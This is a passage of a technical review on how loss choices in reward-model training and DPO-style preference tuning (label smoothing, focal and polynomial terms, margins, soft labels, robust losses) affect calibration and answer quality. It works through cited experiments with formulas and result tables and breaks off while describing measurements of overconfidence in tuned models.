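Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an ECE of 0.183 when trained on UltraFeedback with the original labels and 0.086 when 30% of those labels were flipped.

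If 30% of labels flip at random, an agreement rate of η becomes 0.3 + 0.4η in the training data, so unanimous pairs drop to 0.70 and pairs with 80% agreement to 0.62. This explains why the model's probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased. The ECE also fell, so the original model must have been mostly overconfident.

On average, flipping 30% of labels gives the same loss as label smoothing with targets of 0.7 and 0.3. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence that heavy smoothing can lower a reward model's ECE. The two methods differ in that a network can memorise a flipped label, whereas smoothing adds no randomness.

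Label noise made the models less accurate. The same Llama 2 chat model kept 93.6% of its accuracy on UltraFeedback's evaluation set, while the base version kept only 78.9% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. With half the labels flipped, the data contain no information about preferences. A model that gives every response 0.5 then has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25. A model that reports 0.9 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 but a better Brier score, 0.17. Temperature scaling is a better remedy than noise because it could lower the ECE without reducing accuracy.

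Some datasets also produced more confident models than others, even with the same number of examples. Confidence fell to 0.5 faster as noise increased in models trained on HH-RLHF and on comparisons from the LMSYS chatbot arena, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that HH-RLHF in particular was noisier to begin with. The ECEs of two losses are therefore hard to compare if the reward models were trained on different datasets.

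### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured finished reward models. They tested the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four responses, only one of them correct. They left out a category of ties, which allows several correct answers. To get probabilities they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses:

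P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

They pooled all four predictions for every prompt and sorted them into ten bins of equal width.

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the two rankings did not match exactly. The ten best-calibrated models included some from the Skywork series and some built on Llama. Calibration correlated most strongly with accuracy on safety prompts and on spotting off-topic responses, and least with accuracy on mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer.

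Part of this correlation probably follows from how ECE is calculated. When a model's confidence is close to 100% on every answer, its ECE is close to its error rate, so a more accurate model gets a lower ECE even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Pooling also makes the errors look smaller than they would on pairs. If a model assigns 0.90 to its top-ranked response and 0.033 to each of the other three, and the top-ranked response is correct 70% of the time, then the top probability is 0.20 too high and the others are each 0.067 too low. The pooled ECE averages these four errors to 0.10. A model that assigns 0.25 to all four responses has a pooled ECE of zero.

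The formula for the probabilities in the paper's appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, without exponentiating them. The appendix may use the same symbol for the exponentiated reward. But if the experiment used raw rewards, adding 10 to all of them would change the probabilities, and the ECEs would not describe the Bradley-Terry model.

### The focal term in AdaJudge

*AdaJudge* trains its reward models with a focal term and a temperature. The models combine several summaries of a response into one score. The paper sets γ to 0.5 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for Qwen3-8B, with temperatures of 1.2 or 1.3. It also gives more weight to pairs where annotators expressed a stronger preference.

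The focal term reduces the optimal reward margin, and a temperature above 1 increases it. With these settings, and ignoring the weights, a pair with 80% agreement would have an optimal margin of 1.07 to 1.22, compared with 1.39 under the ordinary loss. The sigmoid of that margin is 0.74 to 0.77, so a model that minimized this loss would be only slightly underconfident.

*AdaJudge* measured accuracy, but not calibration or the quality of a language model trained on the rewards. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.1%, against 67.3% for a baseline that scores a response from its last token. Both used the same loss, so the gain comes from the architecture. The ablations also vary the architecture. For example, removing the layers that refine the language model's representations lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by one point. The paper includes no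 run at γ = 0, so the focal term's effects on accuracy and ECE are unknown.

### Label smoothing

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls label smoothing critical for its reward model. However, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the value of label smoothing depends on the kind of preference pair.

GRAM is a generative reward model: a language model reads a prompt with two responses and answers A or B, and the probability of each letter serves as the preference probability. Wang, Gan and colleagues first train it to write pairs of responses, which needs no preference labels, and then to choose between them. Let z be the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other, and s the weight that smoothing puts on the wrong letter. The smoothed loss is then

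−log σ(z) + sz

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second adds a constant gradient that lowers z. For the chosen s of 0.1, the minimum is at the usual 0.90.

The gains in accuracy are modest:

| Model | Familiar data, without → with smoothing | RewardBench, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, 3 billion parameters | 68.4% → 70.6% | 82.1% → 83.6% |
| Plain generative model, 3 billion | 65.3% → 66.2% | 78.8% → 79.0% |
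| Plain generative model, 8 billion | 66.8% → 67.9% | 80.0% → 80.7% |

The plain models used a standard version of smoothing, which raised GRAM's accuracy by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. On a third test set, of helpful, harmless and honest responses, the smoothing lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.3% to 79.5%. Skipping the first training stage lowered GRAM's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.9 points, so the word "critical" fits that stage better than it fits the smoothing.

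Accuracy peaked with smoothing of s = 0.01 on familiar data and s = 0.1 on RewardBench. It fell on both when s exceeded 0.1.

Wang, Gan and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses above a baseline system's 6.8% of the time with the plain generative reward model, 8.8% with the smoothed one and 12.6% with GRAM. Smoothing therefore improved the language model as well as the ranking, but neither result measures calibration.

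To study where smoothing helps, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten ordinary reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. GPT-4's choices suggest that many of these labels were wrong. Its choice matched the label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

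Label smoothing considerably improved accuracy when training used the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss on these pairs soon fell to zero. Smoothing had almost no effect on pairs whose two responses received nearly equal scores from the ten models. On pairs that were probably mislabelled, both smoothing and flipping the labels limited the damage.

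The theory predicts most of this pattern. Smoothing does not move the optimum for an evenly split pair. It should matter most for pairs whose labels all agree, where the margin would otherwise keep growing. At the optimum, smoothing leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged, so gains in accuracy must come from its effect on what the network learns.

The same study also contains indirect evidence of overconfidence. By about 10,000 training steps, most of the baseline's preference probabilities were close to 0 or 1, on validation pairs as well as training pairs. Yet Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. A calibrated model would rarely be so certain on data with this much disagreement. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped the most suspect tenth of the labels, the probabilities reached the extremes in about half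 as many steps. Cleaner labels therefore made the model more confident, which is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that random flips reduced their models' confidence.

The reinforcement learning experiments applied smoothing only to the suspect pairs and always with a margin term. Reward models with smoothed or corrected labels made PPO more stable, and GPT-4 judged the resulting responses to harmful prompts clearly better than the baseline's. The improvement on ordinary requests was smaller. Because smoothing was combined with the margin term, these experiments do not isolate its effect on the final language model.

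### Margins and graded labels

Some annotators record both which response they prefer and how much better it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to include these grades in the loss. The first subtracts a fixed number from the reward margin inside the sigmoid, the second multiplies the loss by a weight, and the third replaces the label with a softer target.

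These changes affect confidence differently. The table shows what the formulas give for a pair where 80% of annotators prefer the first response, assuming that all annotators choose the same grade, whichever response they prefer.

| Method | Values, from strongest to weakest grade | Sigmoid of the optimal reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted margin | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.90, 0.80 |
| Weight | 3, 2, 1 | 0.80 for every grade |
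| Soft target | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.65, 0.59 |

A subtracted margin makes the model overconfident because the labelled winner has to lead by that margin before the loss treats it as ahead. A weight changes the model's confidence only if annotators who disagree also choose different grades. If the majority says "significantly better", with a weight of 3, and the minority says "slightly better", with a weight of 1, odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.92. When a pair has opposing labels, soft targets count the disagreement twice, in the target and again in the labels. With only one label per pair, they can be calibrated if each target matches the real agreement rate for its grade.

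Afsharrad and colleagues replace these hand-picked values with thresholds that the model learns along with the rewards. With Δ for the reward difference between the two responses and ζ_k for the threshold above grade k,

P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − Δ)

One of their two losses is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed grade. If people assign grades in this way, minimizing this loss gives the true probability of each grade. But they prove that when the model can place every training pair in its correct grade, the rewards and thresholds can grow without limit unless an added penalty restrains them. The strength of that penalty then helps determine the model's confidence. They report benchmark accuracy similar to or better than the older methods' and predictions within one grade of the annotator's about 85% of the time, but a model could achieve both with badly calibrated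 probabilities.

Other methods choose a separate margin for each pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the average margin of their ten earlier models. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, who train reward models for role-playing characters, use the difference between the log-probabilities that the reward model's own text-generating layer gives to the two responses. Unlike the fixed margins in the table, these change sign if the label does. With many labels, the optimum is therefore

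reward margin = adaptive margin + log[η / (1 − η)]

If the ten earlier models had all learned the correct margin of 1.39 for the 80% pair, the new model would learn 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. This assumes a misplaced bracket in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' printed formula, which puts the margin outside the sigmoid, where it could not affect training. In ChARM, a lead of 2 in log-probability would raise the probability for the same pair to 0.97, and a deficit of 2 would lower it to 0.35. An ECE computed from the rewards alone would be misleading for both methods, but subtracting the adaptive margin first would give the correct 0.80.

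ChARM improved preference ranking by 13% over the Bradley-Terry model, and language models tuned on its rewards with DPO did well on role-playing benchmarks. ChARM also adds training pairs that the reward model itself selects, so its margin may account for only part of the gain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that their margin raised accuracy on nearly all kinds of pairs, with a small gain on the ambiguous ones where smoothing had no effect.

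Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, did examine calibration. Their method, MMPO, calculates a soft target for each pair from the difference between the two responses' quality ratings:

target = σ(k × rating difference)

The ratings came from GPT-4 for UltraFeedback and from users' votes for a dataset of Reddit replies. The method works for reward models and for DPO, whose implicit rewards can also rank responses. On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was 73.0% accurate with DPO and 75.6% with MMPO, but on safety prompts its accuracy was 73.7% with DPO and 71.1% with MMPO. GPT-4 also rated the MMPO model's own replies higher than the DPO model's, with scores out of ten of 7.53 and 7.40 after training on UltraFeedback, and 7.23 and 6.49 after training on the Reddit data.

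Kim, Seo and colleagues report that MMPO overfitted less and gave better-calibrated models. This is plausible because soft targets keep the optimal margin finite. But the size of the benefit should depend on k, which they chose by validation accuracy. As k increases from 0.5 to 4.4, the range they plot, the target for a one-point rating difference rises from 0.62 to 0.99. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so the most accurate k may not give the best calibration. Fitting a temperature to the finished model could correct a poorly chosen overall scale.

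### Reward scale in reinforcement learning

The scale of the rewards also affects the language model trained on them, because reinforcement learning maximizes reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. At the optimum, training multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e^(reward margin/β). The table shows the result for a pair with 80% agreement and β = 0.5, assuming each reward model minimizes its loss.

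| Reward model's loss | Reward margin | Multiplier of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.39 | 16 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| Label smoothing, 0.9/0.1 | 1.05 | 8.1 |
| Poly-1, ε = 1 | 1.89 | 44 |
| Subtracted margin of 1 | 2.15 | 74 |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and it also doubles the influence of any bias in the rewards, such as a preference for confident wording. Dividing β by about 2.7 undoes most of the effect of a focal term with γ = 2. Changing β can't correct for label smoothing in the same way, because smoothing shrinks some reward margins more than others. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, it reduces the margin by 20% for a pair with 60% agreement and by 54% for a pair with 99% agreement, so it mainly restrains the highest rewards.

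Some training procedures remove differences in reward scale. In their PPO runs, Wang, Gan and colleagues standardised each reward using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 rewards. A uniform change of scale would therefore have had little effect, so the higher win rate after smoothing must have some other cause, such as better rankings or smaller extremes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PPO without the penalty. The best policy is then the one that maximises reward, whatever the scale, although scale can still affect training. Scale has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, so Wang, Gan and colleagues' results with that method depend only on the ranking.

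GRAM's reward is a probability, which it gets by comparing each new response with a reference response. Suppose two responses beat the reference by margins of 3 and 6. Their rewards are 0.953 and 0.998, a difference of 0.045. If a less confident model halved both margins, the rewards would be 0.818 and 0.953, and the difference would triple to 0.135. Before any standardisation, lower confidence can therefore strengthen the training signal between two good responses when the reward is a probability, whereas it weakens the signal when the reward is a score.

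## Experiments that change the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model, so most experiments on its loss evaluate the tuned model's text. Usually another language model compares this text with a baseline's to produce a win rate. A win rate can show whether a change that should raise or lower confidence also improves the model's answers, but not whether preference probabilities are calibrated, because temperature scaling changes those probabilities without changing the text.

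### Focal terms in both directions

FocalPO shifts weight from pairs the model ranks wrongly to pairs it ranks correctly. Liu and colleagues tested it with γ = 0.05. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the preferences, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, which a reward model ranked.

They used two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts. The table also includes SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model.

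| Model and loss | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3, SimPO | 47.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3, FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral, DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 21.4% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral, FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

FocalPO's only large difference from DPO is a 6.5-point gain in length-controlled win rate on Llama-3. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain most of the other gains. Length correction raised FocalPO's win rate on Llama-3 by 4.9 points and DPO's by only 0.7, which suggests that FocalPO's answers were shorter.

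Liu and colleagues also tried the ordinary focal factor, (1−p)^γ with γ = 1, which gives relatively more weight to misranked pairs. It did worse than DPO. They conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

However, the two focal terms also change how far the model moves from the reference. Near the reference model, FocalPO with γ = 0.05 behaves like DPO with β multiplied by 0.9, while the ordinary focal factor with γ = 1 behaves like DPO with β multiplied by about 1.8. The win rates fell as the effective β rose. DPO runs at those two values of β could show whether the emphasis on correct pairs matters in itself. But a 10% reduction in β seems too small to explain a gain of 6.5 points, so differences during training or chance may also have contributed.

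The paper's appendices include accuracy on six standard benchmarks but no ECE or Brier score. On Llama-3, FocalPO scored higher than DPO on TruthfulQA (59.7% against 56.3%), which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored lower on GSM8K (72.6% against 75.4%), a set of school mathematics problems. More truthful answers would help calibration only if the model's confidence did not rise by more than its accuracy.

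### The polynomial term on image generators

Li and colleagues tested Poly-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an older image generator, using three kinds of preference data. They scored the generated images with models of human taste, and the best α differed between datasets:

| Preference data | Best α |
|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic V2, with its conflicting labels | 8 |
| Artificially easy pairs | Negative |
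| ViPO, their own cleaner dataset | Near 0 |

The Pick-a-Pic V2 experiments covered ten values of α from −1 to 10. The easy pairs came from shuffling the rejected images among prompts, so that each preferred image was paired with one made for a different prompt. With ordinary DPO, the model soon became very confident and learned to reproduce the preferred images instead of learning what made them better.

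On ViPO, results hardly changed for α between −1 and 1, so Li and colleagues used α = 0, which is ordinary DPO. Varying α over that range corresponds, at the optimum, to multiplying β by about 0.7 to 2, so the ViPO results probably don't depend much on β either.

The largest reported gain is on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. SD1.5 scored 42.34 before tuning. After training on Pick-a-Pic V2, it scored 43.00 with Diffusion-DPO, the standard version of DPO for image generators, and 49.87 with Poly-DPO. Most of the improvement came from counting, colours, pairs of objects and matching attributes to objects. On the larger SDXL model, the overall score rose only from 58.02 to 60.34, and counting got worse.

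The Diffusion-DPO scores on GenEval come from publicly released models, whose training may differ from Poly-DPO's in more than the polynomial term. The search over α is a better test because it includes α = 0 under the same conditions. Li and colleagues also tracked four image-quality scores during training on Pick-a-Pic V2, and Poly-DPO levelled off higher than Diffusion-DPO on all four.

They base their claims about confidence on the gradient formula and these image scores, not on a comparison of preference probabilities with human choices. They describe a positive α as "confidence enhancing" and a negative one as "confidence reducing", which matches the location of the loss's minimum. They also write that α = 8 makes the gradient two to three times as strong as DPO's at p = 0.6, but their formula gives 1 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.8 times. The figure of two to three seems to be the gradient weight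 itself, which is 2.3, rather than its ratio to DPO's.

The best values of α would probably make calibration worse. People disagree about many pairs in Pick-a-Pic V2, so a calibrated model should often be unsure, but α = 8 moves the minimum of the loss towards certainty. On the shuffled pairs, a negative α lowers confidence even though high confidence is justified, because nearly everyone would choose the image that fits the prompt. A better explanation for both results is that α controls how far the generator moves from its reference model. A positive α amplifies the weak signal left when conflicting labels partly cancel, while a negative α restrains the strong but uninformative signal from easy pairs.

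Li and colleagues suggest using the best α to diagnose the quality of a dataset, but the best α may also depend on the starting model, which differed between their experiments. They trained the original SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic V2, whereas for the other two datasets they first fine-tuned it on ViPO's preferred images.

### The polynomial term on language models

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, used the same term on language models two years earlier. Their gradient weight is Poly-DPO's multiplied by a constant:

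w(p) = [4α/(1+α)²] × (1−p)(1+αp)

The constant keeps the largest weight at 1, so a larger α changes the relative weights of pairs without increasing the maximum gradient. With α = 8, a pair that the model ranks wrongly with p = 0.05 has a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.95 in DPO. A correctly ranked pair with p = 0.95 has a weight of 0.17, compared with 0.05 in DPO. If a pair's label is wrong, a good model will rank the pair against the label, and the lower weight limits the label's effect on training.

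In addition to using this loss, ROPO repeatedly removes the training pairs with the highest loss and generates new responses to replace some of the removed information. Liang and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets. Even when they flipped 40% of the labels, the win rate fell by at most 4%. This is strong evidence that the whole method tolerates noise, but it does not show how much the polynomial term contributes.

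*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tested the ROPO loss with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on labels from a larger model. Against the larger model's responses, the model trained with ROPO won 86.3% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and 74.1% on harmlessness prompts, while the model trained with DPO won 86.2% and 75.4%. On three datasets of everyday plans, the two models' win rates were within 0.6 points of each other. The experimenters had not flipped any labels, so the small differences fit Li and colleagues' finding that clean data needs little or no polynomial term.

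### Why tolerance of noise can harm calibration

Liang and colleagues prove that random label errors move DPO's preference probability towards 0.5. If 80% of people prefer a response and 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is also DPO's optimal probability. They count this shift as a failure to tolerate noise, but 0.68 exactly matches the recorded labels. It would also match people's real preferences if there were no label errors and 32% of people disagreed.

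The labels alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases. For a pair with 68% recorded agreement, the table shows the optimum of each of five losses and its distance from the true share in each case. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts a fraction of the loss for the reversed label to cancel the effect of label errors at an assumed rate. Conservative DPO smooths the labels instead. Both use a rate of 20% in the table.

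| Loss | Preference probability | If 20% of labels are errors (true share 80%) | If all disagreement is real (true share 68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.68 | 12 points too low | Correct |
| Conservative DPO | 0.61 | 19 points too low | 7 points too low |
| Focal DPO, γ = 2 | 0.57 | 23 points too low | 11 points too low |
| Robust DPO | 0.80 | Correct | 12 points too high |
| Poly-DPO, α = 8 | 0.91 | 11 points too high | 23 points too high |

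Methods that correct for labeling errors raise confidence, while label smoothing and focal loss lower it. Raising confidence is right only if labels disagree because of mistakes and the assumed error rate is accurate.

Filtering out pairs with a high loss can also cause overconfidence. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar pairs, where 80 labels reflect the majority's taste and 20 reflect the minority's. Once a model has learned the majority's taste, the minority labels have the highest loss. If the filter removes those 20, the remaining labels are unanimous and DPO's optimal margin becomes infinite, even if every annotator gave an honest opinion. A model trained on the remaining pairs may write answers that most people like but overestimate how many people like them.

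### Soft labels and votes

Recording how strongly people agree gives DPO a direct way to learn calibrated preference probabilities. The soft-label study estimated these strengths by asking a large PaLM 2 model which of two responses was better. The model's probabilities for the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of presentation, became the soft label. The study then compared DPO, conservative DPO with these labels as its targets, and a new method called geometric DPO (GDPO). For a soft label s, the GDPO loss is

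GDPO loss = −log σ((2s − 1) × reward margin)

In GDPO, an evenly split pair (s = 0.5) contributes no gradient. For any s above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so GDPO has no finite optimum even though it uses soft labels. Conservative DPO has a finite optimum, where the preference probability equals s.

The better-calibrated target did not produce better text. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of a stronger model.

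| Loss | Helpfulness, against PaLM 2-L | Everyday plans, against PaLM 2-L | Everyday plans, against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.2% | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 83.3% | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| GDPO | 88.9% | 85.5% | 72.4% |

Conservative DPO was nevertheless the most accurate of the three, on average, at predicting which of two responses the judge preferred. The study attributes this discrepancy to the mismatch in its toy problem, where the model that fitted the preferences best gave the highest probability to a poor response. The tuned language models were exposed to the same mismatch because they always chose the most likely next token.

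Another possible explanation is that conservative DPO stopped too close to its reference model. With β = 0.1 and a soft label of 0.8, it stops at a log-ratio difference of 13.9 nats, while DPO and GDPO continue. Halving β would let it reach 27.7 nats with the same calibrated probability of 0.8. The study plots results for β from 0.1 to 0.5 only for DPO and GDPO. DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value, so a smaller β might have helped DPO too.

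Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, took their soft labels from the votes on Reddit comments. For comments with v₁ and v₂ votes, the target is

target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c pulls the target towards 0.5 when there are few votes. With c = 1, votes of 101 to 9 give 0.91, 14 to 9 give 0.60, and 15 to 14 give 0.52. Ordinary DPO treats all three results as certain. These targets are probably better than certainty, but they are not agreement rates, because Reddit users vote on each comment separately rather than choosing between two.

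The vote-based version of DPO clearly helped LLaMA 7B. The table gives win rates against the same model before preference tuning, with standard errors of about 1.4 to 2.2 points.

| Loss | Reddit prompts | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, smoothing of 0.3 | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Robust DPO, assumed error rate of 0.3 | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Vote-based DPO | 51.8% | 55.4% |

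DPO made this model worse than before tuning, so the comparison partly measures how well each loss prevents damage. Smoothing every label by the same amount recovered about two-thirds of the vote-based gain on Reddit prompts and 85% on general instructions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the margins, and less from using the votes. With Pythia 2.8B, which DPO did not damage, vote-based DPO raised the win rate only from 52.9% to 53.4% on Reddit prompts and from 55.9% to 57.1% on general instructions.

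Robust DPO's gradient plausibly explains its poor result. With an assumed error rate of 0.3, the gradient weight is still 0.75 when p is close to 1, where DPO's is almost zero. When each pair has only one label, the loss therefore keeps pushing the margin up strongly. The correction works when right and wrong labels balance across many similar examples, but it worsens overfitting when the model can fit each label separately.

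### A DPO variant with a measured ECE

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, did report calibration. Their method breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them. A separate verifier model estimates whether each claim is correct, and other measures detect circular reasoning and unsupported steps. The resulting score is added to the DPO margin, and pairs with uncertain reasoning receive less weight:

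TUR-DPO loss = −w × log σ(DPO margin + γ × score difference)

Here γ sets the strength of the score and is unrelated to focal loss. The weight w lies between 0.05 and 1. It depends on the pair, not on the model's current preference probability as a focal factor does. A fixed weight like this reduces a pair's influence on what the model learns but does not move the minimum of that pair's loss.

Abas and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 614,000 preference pairs covering mathematics, reasoning, factual questions, summaries and dialogue.

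| Model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.112 | 0.211 |
| DPO | 0.101 | 0.198 |
| TUR-DPO | 0.087 | 0.189 |

Calibration improved most for predictions with confidence above 0.9, where the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.2 to 6.4 points. Other preference losses had ECEs between 0.102 and 0.108, so the choice among standard losses made little difference.

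In the ablations, the weights appear to account for most of the improvement in calibration. The ECE was 0.091 with the weights alone, while with the added score alone it was 0.105, slightly worse than DPO. The score, however, raised accuracy on GSM8K more than the weights did. Accuracy was 58.7% with DPO, 58.9% with the weights alone, 60.3% with the score alone and 62.8% with both.

However, Abas and colleagues computed this ECE from the verifier's probabilities and, where available, the confidence of a language-model judge, not from the tuned model's own confidence. Suppose the verifier gives every claim a probability of 0.90. If better training raises the share of correct claims from 0.80 to 0.82, the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08, even if neither the verifier nor the tuned model has changed its confidence. TUR-DPO's lower ECE may therefore come partly from better answers, and it does not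 show that the tuned model's preference probabilities, answer probabilities or stated confidence became better calibrated.

TUR-DPO's calibration results could also be circular, because it trains on signals from the same kind of verifier used to measure calibration. Abas and colleagues repeated the experiment with an independent verifier for training and report similar trends after temperature scaling, which makes it less likely that the model only learned to exploit one verifier. The paper doesn't make clear which tasks the main results cover, because it gives 0.101 and 0.087 both as averages across tasks and as the ECEs on GSM8K.

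Randomly flipping 30% of preference labels raised DPO's ECE from 0.101 to 0.162 and TUR-DPO's from 0.087 to 0.124. Shen and colleagues found the opposite for reward models, but they measured preference probabilities, which label noise made less overconfident. In TUR-DPO's experiments, the flipped labels made the answers less accurate, while the verifier's confidence presumably did not fall as much.

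### Fixing the scale of the rewards

Cal-DPO tries to prevent the reward of the preferred response from falling during training. Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral, on UltraFeedback and compared benchmark accuracy:

| Model | GSM8K | Instruction following (IFEval) | Science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 28.1% | 3.2% | 58.3% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 10.5% | 61.3% |
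| SLiC | 33.7% | 12.5% | 55.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9% | 21.7% | 63.2% |

DPO reduced accuracy in mathematics, while Cal-DPO raised it above its level before preference tuning. SLiC, whose hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, did almost as well as Cal-DPO on GSM8K. Limiting the margin may therefore explain much of Cal-DPO's gain there, but SLiC did not match Cal-DPO on the other two benchmarks. In dialogue, GPT-4 rated Cal-DPO's responses above the dataset's preferred responses in 64.6% of cases, compared with 59.4% for DPO.

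These results are about answer quality. Cal-DPO's preference probabilities are hard to interpret because its formula for them leaves out β. With β = 0.1, a model that reaches Cal-DPO's targets has a preference probability of σ(10), or 0.99995, under this formula, compared with 0.73 under DPO's.

### Would tuning β or stopping early do the same?

A change in β may explain several of these gains, because many of the losses also change how far a model moves from its reference. At the optimum for pairs with up to 80% agreement, Poly-DPO with α = 8 moves the model as far as DPO would with β reduced to between 20% and 42% of its value. Li and colleagues found that a smaller β worked better after fine-tuning on their own data, but for Pick-a-Pic V2 they describe a search over α only. Xiao and colleagues found that a small β usually improved Cal-DPO, while a very large one kept the model too close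 to the reference.

These changes are small compared with the range of β in use. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with β = 0.01, while Abas and colleagues set β = 2 for TUR-DPO. Under ordinary DPO, a pair with 80% agreement would have an optimal log-ratio difference of 139 nats at β = 0.01 and 0.7 nats at β = 2. A new loss tested at only one β might therefore outperform the baseline because the baseline's β was poorly chosen. This is more plausible given Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, in which different losses reached similar best win rates once β was tuned.

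Changing β cannot exactly reproduce the effect of every loss. Poly-DPO with α = 8 enlarges the margins of nearly even pairs more than those of clear ones, whereas a smaller β enlarges all margins by the same factor. If Poly-DPO still did better after a search over β and the learning rate, this difference would be a plausible cause.

Early stopping addresses a different problem, declining performance as training continues. Cho and colleagues attribute DPO's instability over several passes through the data partly to margins that grow without limit, and they note that DPO often needs early stopping. DPO made their LLaMA 7B worse than the original model, so stopping sooner might have recovered some of the gain they obtained with votes. Early stopping would probably not have made DPO as good as Poly-DPO on Pick-a-Pic V2, where DPO's scores rose steadily and then levelled off below Poly-DPO's,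 with no later decline. Poly-DPO also converged in about 4,500 steps, compared with 8,000 for DPO, as expected given that α = 8 makes the initial gradient five times as large.

For preference calibration alone, temperature scaling is an alternative to all of these losses that takes less compute. But it could not have produced conservative DPO's better accuracy at predicting preferences, because it never changes which response the model ranks higher. Soft labels may therefore improve preference probabilities in a way that temperature scaling cannot, even where they lead to worse text.

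## Measurements of overconfidence in finished preference-tuned models

Preference tuning changes answer probabilities indirectly but substantially. Several groups have tested finished models on factual questions and found them overconfident, while the pretrained models they were built from were fairly well calibrated. These studies measure how much overconfidence a focal or polynomial term would have to remove, and how much developers can already remove after training, but none of them adds such a term to preference tuning.

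### Four tuned models on multiple-choice questions

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Tulu (a tuned version of Llama 3.1), Vicuna, Olmo 2 and Mistral. The questions came from a medical exam set, a school science set and MMLU. The prompt asked for a single letter. The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities for the letters A to D to add up to 1 and used the largest as its confidence.

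On 2,000 test questions, the ECE was 19.5% for Tulu, 14.2% for Vicuna, 15.6% for Olmo 2 and 20.1% for Mistral. Mistral answered 63% of the questions correctly, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 83%.

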